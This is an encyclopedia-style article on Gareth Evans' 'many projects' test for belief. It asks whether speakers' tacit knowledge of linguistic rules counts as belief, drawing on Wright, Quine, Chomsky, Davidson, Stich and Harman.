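# Evans' "many projects" test: whether the internal states behind language use are beliefs

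## Theories of meaning and what speakers know of them

In 1981 the British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the many-projects test, under which a mental state is a belief only if it can serve indefinitely many of its possessor's projects, and its effect on each project depends on what else the possessor believes and wants. Evans used the test to argue that speakers do not, in the ordinary sense, believe the rules of their own language, even though something inside them stores those rules and explains how they talk and understand. The argument is part of a long dispute in philosophy and linguistics over whether speakers know the rules of their language, and in what sense they could know rules they cannot state. The argument also bears on animals and computers, whose behaviour may depend on stored information that falls short of belief.

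### Belief, desire and action

To believe something is to take it to be the case. At any given moment, people aren't thinking about most of what they believe, such as that they have a head or that there is a mug on the desk. Most philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, which is an attitude toward a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express one proposition in two languages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form of propositional attitudes as "S A that P", where S is a person, A an attitude and P a sentence. For example, Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, while someone else might doubt or fear the same thing. Philosophers call propositional attitudes intentional states, meaning only that they are about something. Intending to do something is just one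 kind of intentional state.

A belief explains what someone does only in combination with other attitudes, including a desire. A person who believes that it will rain will take an umbrella if they also believe it will keep them dry and do not want to get wet. Someone who likes getting wet may believe just as firmly that it will rain and leave the umbrella at home, so no single kind of behaviour follows from the belief.

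The philosopher Ernest LePore applied this pattern to language in an example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* retells. Cinderella wants to be home by midnight. Arabella shouts "It's almost midnight!" and Cinderella starts to run. To explain this, it seems we must credit Cinderella with the beliefs that Arabella uttered those words, that the words mean that it is almost midnight, and that Arabella is telling the truth. If Cinderella knew no English, she could hold the first and third beliefs but would not run, because she would lack the belief about what the sentence means. LePore's argument therefore gives some reason to think that speakers have beliefs about what whole sentences mean, but it does not address what they believe about single words or about how words combine.

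### Sentences nobody has heard before

Words and their combinations matter because people understand sentences that are new to them. The American linguist Noam Chomsky built his account of language on this ability. A speaker has a finite memory and has heard finitely many sentences, yet can produce and understand any of an unlimited number, and so must have mastered a finite system of rules that generates them. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky held that every speaker has "mastered and internalized a generative grammar", a system of rules that explicitly assigns a structure to each sentence. Speakers need not be aware of these rules and mostly cannot become aware of them, and their reports about their own language may be wrong. Chomsky compared this with vision, where a theory has to explain what a person actually sees, and the person's own account of how they see it is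 at best evidence.

Chomsky called what the speaker has "tacit knowledge", and gave examples to show how easily speakers can overlook it. Few people who read "I had a book stolen" notice that it can be understood in at least three ways: a thief took my book, I hired a thief to take one, or I had almost succeeded in stealing one. A little context brings out each reading, but in his view the reader learns nothing new about English from it.

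Chomsky's other example is subtler. "I persuaded John to leave" and "I expected John to leave" appear to have the same structure. But if either "I expected a specialist to examine John" or "I expected John to be examined by a specialist" is true, so is the other. With "persuaded" in place of "expected", the equivalence disappears, because the first sentence then means that I persuaded the specialist and the second that I persuaded John. He reported that no English grammar he could find, including his own earlier sketches, had recorded the difference. The examples are good evidence that people understand sentences in line with distinctions they have never put into words, but they do not settle whether the states responsible count as knowledge.

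The same issue arose about meaning through the work of the American philosopher Donald Davidson. Davidson (1967), in *Truth and Meaning*, began from the widely held view that the meanings of sentences must depend on the meanings of words, since otherwise nobody could explain how people learn a language at all. He showed how finite rules can cover endless expressions with a very small example, which needs two rules:

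- "Annette" refers to Annette.
- If "the father of" stands in front of an expression that refers to a person, the whole refers to that person's father.

Anyone can use these two rules to work out what "the father of the father of Annette" refers to, by applying the first rule once and the second twice. The same method works for a string of any length.

Davidson wanted something similar for whole sentences. For every sentence of a language, the theory should yield a statement of the conditions under which that sentence is true, such as "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white." The main task is to derive each condition from the parts of the sentence. The resulting statement looks trivial when the sentence and the condition are both in English, but less so when the sentence is in German. Someone who knows what it would take for each sentence to be true understands the language,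 in one good sense, so Davidson called a theory of this form a theory of meaning. Its axioms are its basic statements about words and ways of combining them, and its theorems are the statements about whole sentences that follow from the axioms.

Davidson himself took little interest in whether speakers know such a theory, but philosophers who took up his programme did, because of what they hoped the theory would explain. Crispin Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, listed three of their questions: how speakers with finite abilities can understand a potential infinity of sentences, how they can learn a language in a finite time, and how they can understand sentences they have never met. A philosopher can write down axioms that yield all the right theorems without studying any speakers, but the axioms explain what speakers can do only if they correspond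 to something in the speakers.

### A language of 100 sentences

To study that correspondence without the complications of English, Evans imagined a language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, as in "Fa", so the language has 100 sentences. Suppose that "a" refers to John and "b" to Harry, and that "F" means bald and "G" means happy. Evans considered two theories of meaning for this language.

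The first theory, T1, is a list of 100 axioms, one for each sentence. For example, "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald, "Fb" is true if and only if Harry is bald, and "Ga" is true if and only if John is happy. Every theorem is already an axiom, so there is nothing to derive.

The second, T2, has 21 axioms. Ten assign a bearer to each name, ten give the condition that an object must meet to satisfy each predicate, and the last covers combination. In T2 the meaning of "Fa" takes some steps to reach:

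1. "a" refers to John. (Axiom for the name "a".)
2. An object satisfies "F" if and only if it is bald. (Axiom for the predicate "F".)
3. A sentence that couples a predicate with a name is true if and only if the object to which the name refers satisfies the predicate. (Axiom of combination.)
4. "Fa" is true if and only if the object to which "a" refers satisfies "F". (From 3, applied to "Fa".)
5. "Fa" is true if and only if John satisfies "F". (From 1 and 4.)
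6. "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. (From 2 and 5.)

Line 6 is an axiom of T1 and a theorem of T2. The same is true for the other 99 sentences, so the two theories agree on every sentence of the language.

T1 and T2 reach the same results with different numbers of axioms, and the gap grows with the vocabulary. For *n* names and *m* predicates, a list like T1 needs *n* × *m* axioms, while a compositional theory like T2, which works out what a sentence means from its parts, needs *n* + *m* + 1. An eleventh name would add ten axioms to T1 and one to T2. With a thousand names and a thousand predicates, the totals would be 1,000,000 and 2,001. A finite list cannot cover a language with infinitely many sentences, such as English, so Evans needed a toy language with finitely many. Both kinds of theory are possible there, so one can ask what would make one of them, and not the other, the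 right account of a speaker's competence.

### Quine's challenge

The American philosopher W. V. Quine had already pressed that question against Chomsky in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970). He imagined two grammars of English, one in the old Latin style and one by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen, which allow the same infinite set of sentences. Boys at one school in Denmark learn English by the first grammar and boys at another school learn it by the second, but they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* what all the boys do, meaning that they describe it correctly, but each grammar *guides* only the boys who learned English by it. For Quine, a rule guides someone only if that person knows the rule and can state it. Native speakers of English fit both grammars but are guided by neither.

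A thing can fit a rule without knowing it, as falling stones fit the law of gravity. The equations of mechanics describe a cyclist who rounds a corner, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and nobody supposes that the cyclist must know them. Chomsky needed something between the two conditions, a rule that speakers follow though they cannot state it, so that one of two equivalent grammars could be right about them and the other wrong. Quine objected that nobody had said what would count as evidence for such a rule, though he did not call the idea impossible. Suppose that one grammar divides a sentence "ABC" into "AB" and "C", and an equivalent grammar divides it into "A" and "BC". Asking native speakers which division is the real one does not settle the matter, because the linguist who asks does not yet know what the question means.

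Quine argued that the claim about what speakers have in mind has content only where rival grammars are about equally manageable. If every rival were hopelessly complicated, all speakers would presumably share the simple grammar, but linguists could then carry on as before, choosing the simplest grammar that fits, and the claim would add nothing. He suggested that evidence might lie in speakers' readiness to accept some transformations of a sentence, or some inferences from it, and not others.

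Chomsky's "persuaded" and "expected" sentences seem to be evidence of this sort. A grammar that gave both verbs the same structure might allow all the right strings of words but still be wrong about which sentences mean the same thing. But such evidence cannot distinguish T1 from T2. The two theories give the same truth conditions for all 100 sentences, so they also imply the same things about which sentences are equivalent and which follow from which. Any evidence that a speaker's competence matches T2 and not T1 must therefore come from something other than the speaker's judgements about what sentences mean. Evans looked for it in the causes of those judgements.

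### Explicit, implicit and tacit knowledge

If the speaker had learned T2 from a textbook, there would be no puzzle. *Explicit knowledge* is knowledge that a person can put into words, and the blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) observes that explicitly knowing one such theory would be very different from explicitly knowing another. One student could recite a list of 100 sentences with their meanings, while another could recite 21 axioms and derive the meanings from them. But nobody learns a first language this way. Thomas Nagel suggested in 1969 that speakers who hear an accurate rule of grammar often recognise it "from the inside", much as a patient in psychoanalysis comes to acknowledge a buried feeling. That may be true of simple rules, but it is hard to believe of the technical apparatus of a modern grammar or theory of meaning. The blog post notes that ordinary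 speakers do not say "Yes of course" when they meet one.

That leaves two possibilities. *Implicit knowledge* is knowledge that a person cannot put into words but that is still a propositional attitude, so it can combine with the person's other beliefs and desires and be their reason for thinking or doing something. *Tacit knowledge* is a state that carries information and explains linguistic ability but is not a propositional attitude. If speakers implicitly know the axiom of combination in T2, they believe it and rely on that belief when they work out what "Fa" means. If they know it only tacitly, some internal state produces the right results, and they need not have any beliefs about the axiom.

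Authors do not all use the terms with these meanings, so readers have to check each author's usage. Wright uses "implicit knowledge" for genuine beliefs about meaning, while Evans uses "tacit knowledge" for states that are not beliefs. Wright remarked in a footnote that he did not know why Evans had chosen such mental-sounding words for his account. Chomsky uses "tacit knowledge" for something he thinks the speaker "actually knows". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies "tacit" to any knowledge of language that speakers cannot express, and leaves open what sort of state it is. The abstract of *Dummett's Notion of Implicit Knowledge* describes Michael Dummett's notion as neither purely theoretical nor purely practical, nor unconscious in Chomsky's sense. So "speakers tacitly know the rules" may mean in one paper that speakers have beliefs about the rules, and in another that they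 do not.

Evans' "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" was a reply to Wright's paper on rule-following, objectivity and the theory of meaning. Both papers appeared in the 1981 collection *Wittgenstein: To Follow a Rule*. By 1986 Wright suspected that Evans' case against implicit knowledge of the axioms was decisive, though he rejected what Evans proposed instead.

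## Evans' argument that a belief must serve many projects

In the third section of "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge", Evans argues against implicit knowledge of the axioms by comparing a rat and a person who both avoid a poisonous food.

### The rat and the person

A rat that falls sick after eating something poisonous will avoid that food and anything that looks or smells like it. People might casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous. A person who avoids the same food may believe this too, and on most days the rat and the person will behave alike. But the person could do many other things with the information. Wright, retelling Evans' argument, listed some of them, along with some of the desires and beliefs behind each.

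| What the person does | What the person wants | What else the person believes |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids the food | To stay well | Eating poison causes illness |
| Keeps the family away from it | To protect them | They might eat it otherwise |
| Makes sure that the family eats it | To harm them | They do not know that it is poisonous |
| Takes small amounts that increase daily | To become immune | Gradual exposure builds immunity, and immunity may be useful |
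| Takes a large amount | To die | A large amount is fatal |
| Takes a smaller amount | To escape an obligation | A smaller amount will only incapacitate, and illness is an excuse |

The belief that the food is poisonous is the same in every row, yet it leads one person to avoid the food and another to eat it. Only the first row applies to the rat. Wright thinks it makes no sense to credit a rat with a wish to die or do harm. The only desire anyone would attribute to it here is to avoid distress, so its supposed belief could only lead it to avoid the food. Saying that the rat believes the food is poisonous therefore adds nothing to saying that the food once made it sick and that it now tends to avoid it.

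Wright also described a rat that might count as having a belief. It would move some of the food to where an aggressor feeds, stop its young from eating it and put a little in an experimenter's tea. Each action would need a different desire, but a single piece of information about the food would help to explain them all. The rat is imaginary, and what real rats can do is a matter for experiment.

### What the test requires

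Waights Hickman (2020), in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, quotes Evans as saying that a belief is "at the service of many distinct projects", and that what it contributes to each depends on what else the person believes (Evans 1981, p. 134). This test has several parts, and a state might satisfy some but not others.

One strand is about action. A belief combines with desires and intentions to produce behaviour, as in each row of the table.

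Beliefs also produce further beliefs, whether or not anyone acts on them. Someone who believes that the food is poisonous and learns that the dog has eaten it will conclude that the dog is in danger. If they then hear that the dog is well, they may begin to doubt that the food was poisonous. But an animal could use its information about the food in one way when hungry and in another when guarding its young, and never draw a new conclusion from it. Evidence that a state serves several goals is therefore not by itself evidence that it takes part in reasoning.

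The remaining strand is about concepts. Nobody can believe that a mushroom is poisonous without some concept of being poisonous. Skidelsky (2007), in *La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico*, explains how Evans got from projects to concepts:

1. To put a belief to many uses, a person must be sensitive to what it follows from and what follows from it.
2. This sensitivity depends on the parts of the belief. Some conclusions follow from "this mushroom is poisonous" because it is about this mushroom, and others because it is about being poisonous.
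3. To hold the belief is therefore to exercise two abilities, one for thinking about the mushroom and one for thinking about being poisonous.
4. Each ability can be exercised in other thoughts. A person who can think that this mushroom is poisonous and that the berry is ripe can also think that the mushroom is ripe and that the berry is poisonous.

On this account, having concepts means being able to recombine abilities in this way, a requirement Evans later called the Generality Constraint. Nothing in the story of the rat suggests that it has this ability. The rat reacts to a look and a smell, and need not be able to think of anything else as poisonous.

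An unconscious belief could pass Evans' test if it influenced enough of what a person thought and did, so his argument does not depend on speakers' inability to state the rules of their language. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin Davies later listed three differences between tacit and ordinary knowledge: people cannot bring tacit knowledge to consciousness, they have only a tacit grasp of its concepts, and it is inferentially isolated from the other things they know. Only the second and third differences correspond to parts of Evans' test. The first is part of a similar test that Stephen Stich had proposed in 1978.

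### Possible uses and systems of belief

Evans' test concerns what a person would do with a belief if their other beliefs and desires were different, since no one actually puts a belief to indefinitely many uses. A person might learn that a certain mushroom is poisonous, avoid it for forty years and never use the information for anything else. Their behaviour towards the mushroom would be no more varied than the rat's towards its food, so a test that counted actual uses would treat the two alike. But if the person had wanted to protect a child, they would have warned the child about the mushroom.

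For the same reason, how often a state is active does not affect whether it is a belief. A rat that has refused a food a thousand times has still used its information in only one way. Waights Hickman makes the same point about the axioms of a theory of meaning, which could help produce an unlimited number of beliefs, though all of them would be about what sentences mean.

Evans' argument does not require a belief to be useful, although the phrase "many projects" can also suggest this. John Campbell objected in 1982 that knowledge of the plot of *Bleak House* serves rather few projects, though it is plainly knowledge. Wright replied that it does serve many in the relevant sense, because what it leads a person to do changes with the person's other beliefs and desires. Someone who knows the plot may recount it to help a friend with an exam, give away the ending out of spite or keep quiet out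 of kindness. Wright's reply seems right, and it shows that the test is more about this flexibility than about how many purposes a piece of information is useful for.

The word "potentially" needs some limit, however, because with enough changes to its brain, a rat could do anything a person can. The sensible reading is that we vary the subject's other beliefs and desires, within the range such a subject could have, and keep the state itself fixed. On that reading, the rat's information fails the test because the rat has too few other attitudes for it to combine with. A speaker of a language has plenty of other attitudes, so Evans has to show that the state storing an axiom cannot combine with them.

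The test also makes belief holistic, meaning that one can sensibly ascribe a belief to someone only as part of a whole system of beliefs and desires. To see why, suppose that believing a food is poisonous were just a matter of being disposed to avoid it. The person building up immunity has the belief but eats the food, so the definition would have to say that the believer avoids the food *if they want to stay well*. But someone who wants to stay well may eat it anyway because they think they have an antidote. A further clause about antidotes would then fail for someone who believes that a gunman will shoot anyone who refuses the meal. Each new clause brings in another belief or desire, which would be just as hard to define by behaviour.

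For the rat, the first definition works well enough. Wright took the example to show that explaining behaviour by belief is worthwhile only when the subject's attitudes are organised richly enough to block such simple definitions. It is unclear how rich this organisation must be. Even for the rat with designs on the tea, Wright said only that we "might begin to feel an incentive" to explain its behaviour this way, so the test probably has a wide grey area between clear believers and clear non-believers.

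### The state behind a name

In Evans' language of 100 sentences, one axiom of the compositional theory T2 is that "a" refers to John. Suppose some state inside a speaker stores this information. When the speaker hears "Fa", the state helps produce the belief that the sentence is true if and only if John is bald. When the speaker hears "Ga", it helps produce the belief that the sentence is true if and only if John is happy. It also helps produce a corresponding belief for each of the other eight sentences that contain "a".

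A speaker's desires make no difference to what the stored information contributes to understanding a sentence. Suppose one speaker loves John and another hopes to humiliate him. Both hear "Fa" and take it to mean that John is bald. The first may change the subject and the second may repeat the remark to everyone in the room, but this difference arises after they have understood the sentence.

Evans concluded that such a state is unlike a belief. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* quotes him as writing that the information is "not even potentially at the service of any other project" (1981, p. 133). He added that it cannot interact with the agent's other beliefs to yield new ones, and called the state "inferentially insulated from the rest of the subject's thoughts and beliefs".

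Evans drew two further contrasts with belief in the same passage. He held that a speaker does not use rational thought to apply the information to a sentence, as a person might weigh the fact that a food is poisonous before deciding what to serve. A person who knows that a food is poisonous may also eat some absent-mindedly, and we would say that they knew but were not thinking. Evans denied that we can make sense of a speaker who, in the same way, still has the information about "a" but goes wrong because they did not think of the axiom at the time. His view allows that speakers make mistakes because of tiredness or noise, but never because they fail to call the axiom to mind.

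Evans also held that the speaker need not have the concepts a theorist uses to state the axiom. The speaker must be able to think about John, since the resulting belief is about him, but may have no concept of reference or of an object's satisfying a predicate. In the quoted passage, Evans said that we need not credit the speaker with these concepts because the state is isolated. Skidelsky reports that Davies reversed this order of explanation and held that beliefs can combine in inference because their contents are conceptual. If Evans' order is right, the point about concepts is not independent evidence against the view that the speaker has beliefs about the axioms, because it holds only if the state is isolated.

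Evans said that the information cannot combine even with other tacit "beliefs" to yield further beliefs, which seems too strong as worded. In his own example, the state for "a" and the state for "F" together produce the belief that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. He presumably meant that the states combine only in this one fixed way and cannot enter into the speaker's reasoning in general. His argument needs only this weaker claim.

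A more serious worry is that people seem to have ordinary beliefs about names. A speaker who finds an envelope marked "a", and believes that "a" refers to John, can deliver the letter to John or hide it from him. Evans could reply that this speaker has two states with the same content, an ordinary belief that explains what happens to the letter and an isolated state that explains how the speaker understands sentences. Skidelsky, setting out Stich's view, draws a similar distinction between believing something and merely storing the same information. But Evans would then need a reason to think there are two states rather than one, which is hard to give for names. Evans' view is much easier to accept for the axiom of combination, which gives the conditions under which a sentence made of a predicate and a name is true, because few speakers have any opinion about that axiom that they could use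 elsewhere.

### The argument in steps

For the state that stores any axiom of a theory of meaning, the argument goes as follows:

1. A state is a belief only if it can serve indefinitely many of the subject's projects, with its effect on each depending on the subject's other beliefs and desires.
2. The state that stores an axiom shows itself only when the subject speaks or understands the language.
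3. No change in the subject's other beliefs and desires would put the state to any other use.
4. The state cannot combine with the subject's beliefs in general to yield new beliefs.
5. So the state does not meet the condition in premise 1. (From 3 and 4.)
6. So the state is not a belief. (From 1 and 5.)
7. To know something, in the ordinary sense, one must believe it.
8. So a speaker does not know an axiom, in the ordinary sense, just by having the state that stores it. (From 6 and 7.)

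The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Premise 7 is a standard assumption about knowledge. Premise 2 gives some support to premise 3 but does not establish it, because a state that has served only one purpose may still be available for others, as was the belief of the person who simply avoided the mushroom. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends mainly on premises 1, 3 and 4.

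Premise 3 also depends on how one counts projects. People use language to promise, warn, insult and console. If each of these counts as a separate project to which the axiom contributes, the axiom serves many projects. To keep the premise, Evans has to say that the speaker's beliefs about whole sentences serve these projects, while the axiom serves only to produce those beliefs. Premise 3 is therefore plausible only if a speaker's desires and other beliefs never involve the meanings of a sentence's parts, only the meaning of the whole. Waights Hickman accepts premise 1 but argues that they often do involve the meanings of the parts, so she rejects premises 3 and 4. She reports that Jonathan Knowles and Bernhard Weiss suggest instead rejecting premise 1 for knowledge that a person cannot put into words. Evans himself dismissed the idea that speakers' grasp of the axioms is an ordinary propositional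 attitude, calling it a "mysterious and confused position" (p. 134).

Evans' argument is only about belief and the knowledge that involves it, but philosophers have often taken the conclusion to be wider. Miller (1997), in *Tacit Knowledge*, describes a set of arguments for the conclusion that tacit knowledge of the axioms is not a "genuine propositional attitude or intentional state" at all. An intention is also an intentional state, and Wright noticed that Evans had not ruled out that speakers *intend* what the axioms state. Perhaps they intend to use "a" for John, and the axioms are conventions they intend to uphold.

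Wright thought that intentions, like beliefs, can show themselves in many ways, so it is a mistake to think they suit the role better because they are less flexible. A person can show in any number of ways that they believe a food is poisonous. Only not eating the food *fulfils* the intention to avoid it, but many other actions can *reveal* that intention, including failed attempts and anything else the person thinks will help. Someone who throws away the wrong jar reveals the intention as clearly as someone who throws away the right one. To show that speakers intend to conform to an axiom, and are not merely disposed to speak in line with it, one would have to find similar misguided attempts or changes of approach in their use of words.

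The appeal to conventions also leads back to belief. On the philosopher David Lewis' account, people who share a convention expect one another to keep to it. A speaker would therefore have to believe that others will conform to the axioms, and one can again ask how that belief differs from a disposition to expect the right thing of each new sentence. Wright did not prove that no intentional state could fill this role, and he left the matter to the reader's judgement, but his reply puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes one.

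### A condition on belief or a complaint about explanation

The step-by-step argument treats the many-projects test as a necessary condition, so a state that fails it is not a belief. The argument does not need the test to be sufficient, and the test cannot be sufficient. If Wright is right about intentions, they also show themselves in many ways that depend on what else the person believes and wants, yet they are not beliefs. Passing the test might still show that a state is an intentional state of some kind. A rat's failing the test would count against its believing that the food is poisonous, but we would need a further argument to conclude from its passing that it has this belief.

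Some of Wright's remarks suggest that Evans was instead objecting to an idle explanation. Wright wrote that explanations by belief and desire are "so much idle patter" unless the subject has a rich system of interacting attitudes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about language using Occam's razor, the rule that one should not assume more than the facts require. Nobody needs to assume that a cyclist knows the equations of mechanics, and those who say that speakers know the rules of their language have to show that this knowledge explains something that a correct description of their behaviour leaves out.

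On this second reading, the argument reaches the weaker conclusion that we have no good reason to credit the speaker with a belief. The speaker could still have one that makes no detectable difference. This conclusion is also easier to overturn, because a single new kind of behaviour might give the belief something to explain.

Evans' own words favour the first reading. He wrote that tacit knowledge of linguistic rules does not consist of "states of the same kind" as those we ordinarily call belief and knowledge (p. 133), which is a claim about what the states are, and not only about what we have reason to say. The second reading is more useful for defending premise 1. If we call a state a belief to explain how one piece of information can lead to different actions as the subject's other attitudes change, then we have no reason to call a state a belief when it always has the same kind of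 effect. That is a good reason to accept the test, though perhaps not a decisive one, since beliefs might have other essential features, such as being true or false, that a state with only one kind of effect could share.

The objection that positing a belief adds nothing to the explanation must also be narrower for the speaker than for the rat. A past illness and a present habit seem to cover everything that needs explaining about the rat. But a speaker can understand sentences never heard before, and describing that ability does not explain it. Evans agreed that the internal state helps to explain the ability, but he objected to calling the state a belief and proposed to treat it as a disposition instead.

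## Stich's earlier test: inferential isolation and access to consciousness

Three years before Evans, Stich (1978) argued in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* for much the same view, that the information behind a speaker's use of language does not amount to belief. His linguistic example was rules of grammar rather than axioms about meaning, and his argument did not depend on what speakers want.

Stich started from an old problem about inference. People infer many of their beliefs from other beliefs, but they cannot infer all of them, or the chain of inference would be circular or endless. Descartes and his followers thought the chain starts with beliefs about one's own mind, such as how things look. Some later philosophers allowed it to start with beliefs about one's surroundings, such as the belief that a pig is nearby when a pig comes into view. On either account, something has to happen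 in the mind before the first belief forms. Stich called the states involved *subdoxastic*, meaning that they help cause beliefs without being beliefs themselves.

### Grammar, dots and pupils

One of Stich's examples is stored grammar. After seeing a few examples of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, people with no training can sort new sentences quite consistently. Someone who judges a new sentence grammatical presumably believes that it is, but cannot say how they reached the judgement. Stich thought it plausible that a mechanism in the speaker draws on stored information about the language's grammar and also helps people speak and understand.

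Stich also counted as subdoxastic the states that record binocular disparity, the slight difference between the two eyes' images that serves as a cue to depth. Bela Julesz showed that disparity can produce an impression of depth by itself. He filled a grid of 100 by 100 cells with random black and white dots, so that the pattern gave no clue to depth. When people saw an identical copy with each eye, the pattern looked flat. When he shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section seemed to stand in front of the rest if he had moved it towards the nose, and behind it if he had moved it towards the ears. The viewers could not say why some dots looked nearer, though some mechanism must have measured the disparity.

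In the remaining example, E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a woman, one of which he had retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in the retouched photograph, but they generally could not identify any difference. Presumably some state recorded the size of the pupils and influenced their judgement. Stich's argument requires only that such a state be possible, so it does not depend on how reliable Hess' result is.

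Stich thought it intuitively obvious that these states are not beliefs. He had not yet argued for this, and he set out to find the features of belief that explain the intuition.

### Access to consciousness

An adult who believes that it is raining will normally say yes when asked whether it is. They can usually also say that they *believe* it is raining. This is a separate ability, because toddlers can often answer the question about the rain but not the one about their belief. Someone who is paralysed or wants to lie will not give the true answer, but the question will still bring the belief to mind. Stich grouped these abilities as access to consciousness.

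Speakers lack this kind of access to the rules of their grammar. If they did have it, Stich remarked, linguists would find grammars far easier to write. The people who looked at Julesz' dots could not report the disparity between their retinal images either, because they were aware only of which dots looked nearer.

Hess' photographs are harder to classify. If he had asked the men whether the pupils were larger in one picture, some of them might have looked again and noticed. That resembles ordinary belief, since people don't think about most of their beliefs until something prompts them. Stich replied that a man asked about the pupils forms a new belief, perhaps with help from the subdoxastic state, whereas a woman asked for her mother's maiden name recalls a belief she already had. This is plausible, but conscious access can't distinguish the two cases, because the person ends up able to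 answer in both.

Unconscious beliefs are a further difficulty. Stich allowed for those that psychoanalysts describe by supposing that some mechanism blocks the access a person would otherwise have. He was much more reluctant to recognise beliefs that are by nature closed to awareness. Skidelsky reports Davies' objection that, for all we know, a blocking mechanism might also prevent speakers from accessing the rules of their grammar. To rule that out, we would need some further difference between grammar and unconscious belief, and that difference would then be the real mark of belief. Stich had partly conceded the point by saying that evidence of active blocking might lead us to reclassify an apparently subdoxastic state as a belief.

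Davies also used Jerry Fodor's observation that people who believe "p" and "if p then q" often conclude "q" and can give the two premises as their reasons, yet may be unable to state the general rule they are following. Their commitment to the rule is not conscious, but it hardly seems subdoxastic. One could reply that the test of conscious access applies only to states, not to the processes that operate on them. Davies thought this reply would undermine the treatment of grammar as subdoxastic, because grammatical rules are probably built into the mind's processes too. Skidelsky disagrees because linguistic processes have to operate on representations, which are states that speakers cannot access. Her answer seems to save the test for those representations but not for the rules themselves.

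### Inferential promiscuity

Stich's other mark of belief is inferential integration. He wrote that beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help to produce almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. For example, someone who believes that there is a mug on the desk, and that *if* there is a mug on the desk then Maria missed her train, can infer that Maria missed her train. Since people can come to believe conditionals that link almost any two topics, there is hardly any limit to what a belief can help them infer.

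A sensible version of Stich's condition requires a belief to combine with a great many other beliefs, but not all of them, because people miss some of the conclusions that follow from what they believe. For example, Marley-Payne points out in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* that someone who can spell "deny" may be unable to think of a four-letter word that ends in "-eny". Stich did not claim that people draw every such conclusion, or that their inferences are always valid.

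Subdoxastic states have far fewer connections with beliefs than beliefs have with one another. To show this, Stich imagined a speaker who has stored a rule of grammar, *r*, and who comes to believe that if *r* is correct, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken.

| | Someone who only stores *r* | Someone who believes *r* |
|---|---|---|
| State with the content *r* | A stored rule, used in understanding sentences | An explicit belief |
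| Other premise | The belief that if *r*, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken | The same belief |
| Result | No conclusion about Chomsky | The belief that Chomsky is seriously mistaken |

The person on the left may be just as clever and know just as much linguistics. A professional linguist stores *r* as other speakers do, but cannot draw the conclusion until their research leads them to believe *r*. A linguist who wrongly believes that *r* is a rule of the language will probably draw the conclusion anyway, although nobody's language system stores *r*. So what people infer about Chomsky depends on what they believe about *r*, not on whether they store it.

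We can tell how this would come out without running an experiment, and even Marley-Payne, who rejects Stich's wider view of belief, accepts the verdict. The example assumes that people store grammar as separate rules, which Stich himself doubted. If they store it in some other form, the example would need a different *r*, but there is no reason to expect that *r* to combine with beliefs about Chomsky any better.

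The dots illustrate isolation in the other direction, which concerns what can produce a state. Let *d* be the proposition that a certain dot on the left retina is five seconds of arc (1/720 of a degree) nearer the nose than the matching dot on the right retina. A person might come to believe *d* because a trustworthy experimenter told them so or because they read it off an instrument. Almost any belief "p" could lead them to believe *d*, if they also believed "if p then *d*". But probably no belief could produce the subdoxastic state that represents *d*.

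Inferential integration also gives Stich a reason to deny that Hess' subjects believed, before anyone asked, that the woman's pupils were larger in the retouched picture. Suppose one subject believed that her earlobes were much larger in that picture. If he also believed that her pupils were larger, he might conclude that several of her features were. If he had only the subdoxastic state, he would probably not draw this conclusion unless he first noticed the pupils.

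Skidelsky sets out several objections that Mark Richard made in 1994 to the idea of promiscuity. Someone may believe that there will be trouble if Twain is asleep, and that Clemens is asleep, but not expect trouble because they do not know that Twain and Clemens are the same man. Both states are plainly beliefs, and they fail to combine only because they represent the man in different ways. Perhaps the stored rule fails to combine with the belief about Chomsky for a similar reason, if the language system represents *r* in a different format from beliefs.

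But a person can connect the beliefs about Twain and Clemens by learning a single fact, and both beliefs then contribute to the conclusion. It is hard to see what a speaker could learn that would do the same for the stored rule. If a linguist told the speaker that their language system stores *r*, the speaker might draw the conclusion about Chomsky, but from a new belief about *r* and not from the stored state. A difference in format may well explain why subdoxastic states are isolated, but it does not show that they are not.

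Richard also argued that subdoxastic states may count as promiscuous if an inference is just one state causing another. A stored rule helps cause a belief about a sentence, which can then cause beliefs about anything, so one could treat the whole chain as an inference from the rule. But the rule affects the later beliefs only through beliefs about sentences. An explicit belief in *r* can combine directly with a belief about Chomsky, whether or not anyone has uttered a sentence that *r* applies to. Stich's contrast still holds if we count only the inferences in which a state can itself serve as a premise.

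### Harman's view that whatever figures in inference is a belief

The philosopher Gilbert Harman drew no such line. Harman (1973), in *Thought*, defined mental states by their role in a functional system, so it was natural for him to treat a state as a belief if it did the work of one. His argument, as Stich reconstructs it, has two premises:

1. Perception involves inference all the way back to the stimulation of the senses.
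2. Only beliefs can figure in inference.
3. So sensory stimulations, and the states that lead from them to ordinary perceptual beliefs, are themselves beliefs.

In support of premise 1, Harman pointed out that people judge how far away things are from cues such as one surface overlapping another. We naturally say that they infer the distance, just as we say that a computer infers a conclusion. They cannot infer it from how things look, because those cues have already helped determine how things look. Harman could find no more basic level of visual experience where the inference might start, so he traced it back to the retina. If he was right, a stored rule of grammar that figures in inference is also a belief, however isolated it is.

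Stich largely accepted premise 1. He thought its truth depends on whether the processes behind perception resemble ordinary reasoning, not on how naturally people use the word "infer", and he expected the resemblance to be close. He rejected premise 2, arguing that if inference occurs deep in the visual system, we have discovered that states other than beliefs can take part in it.

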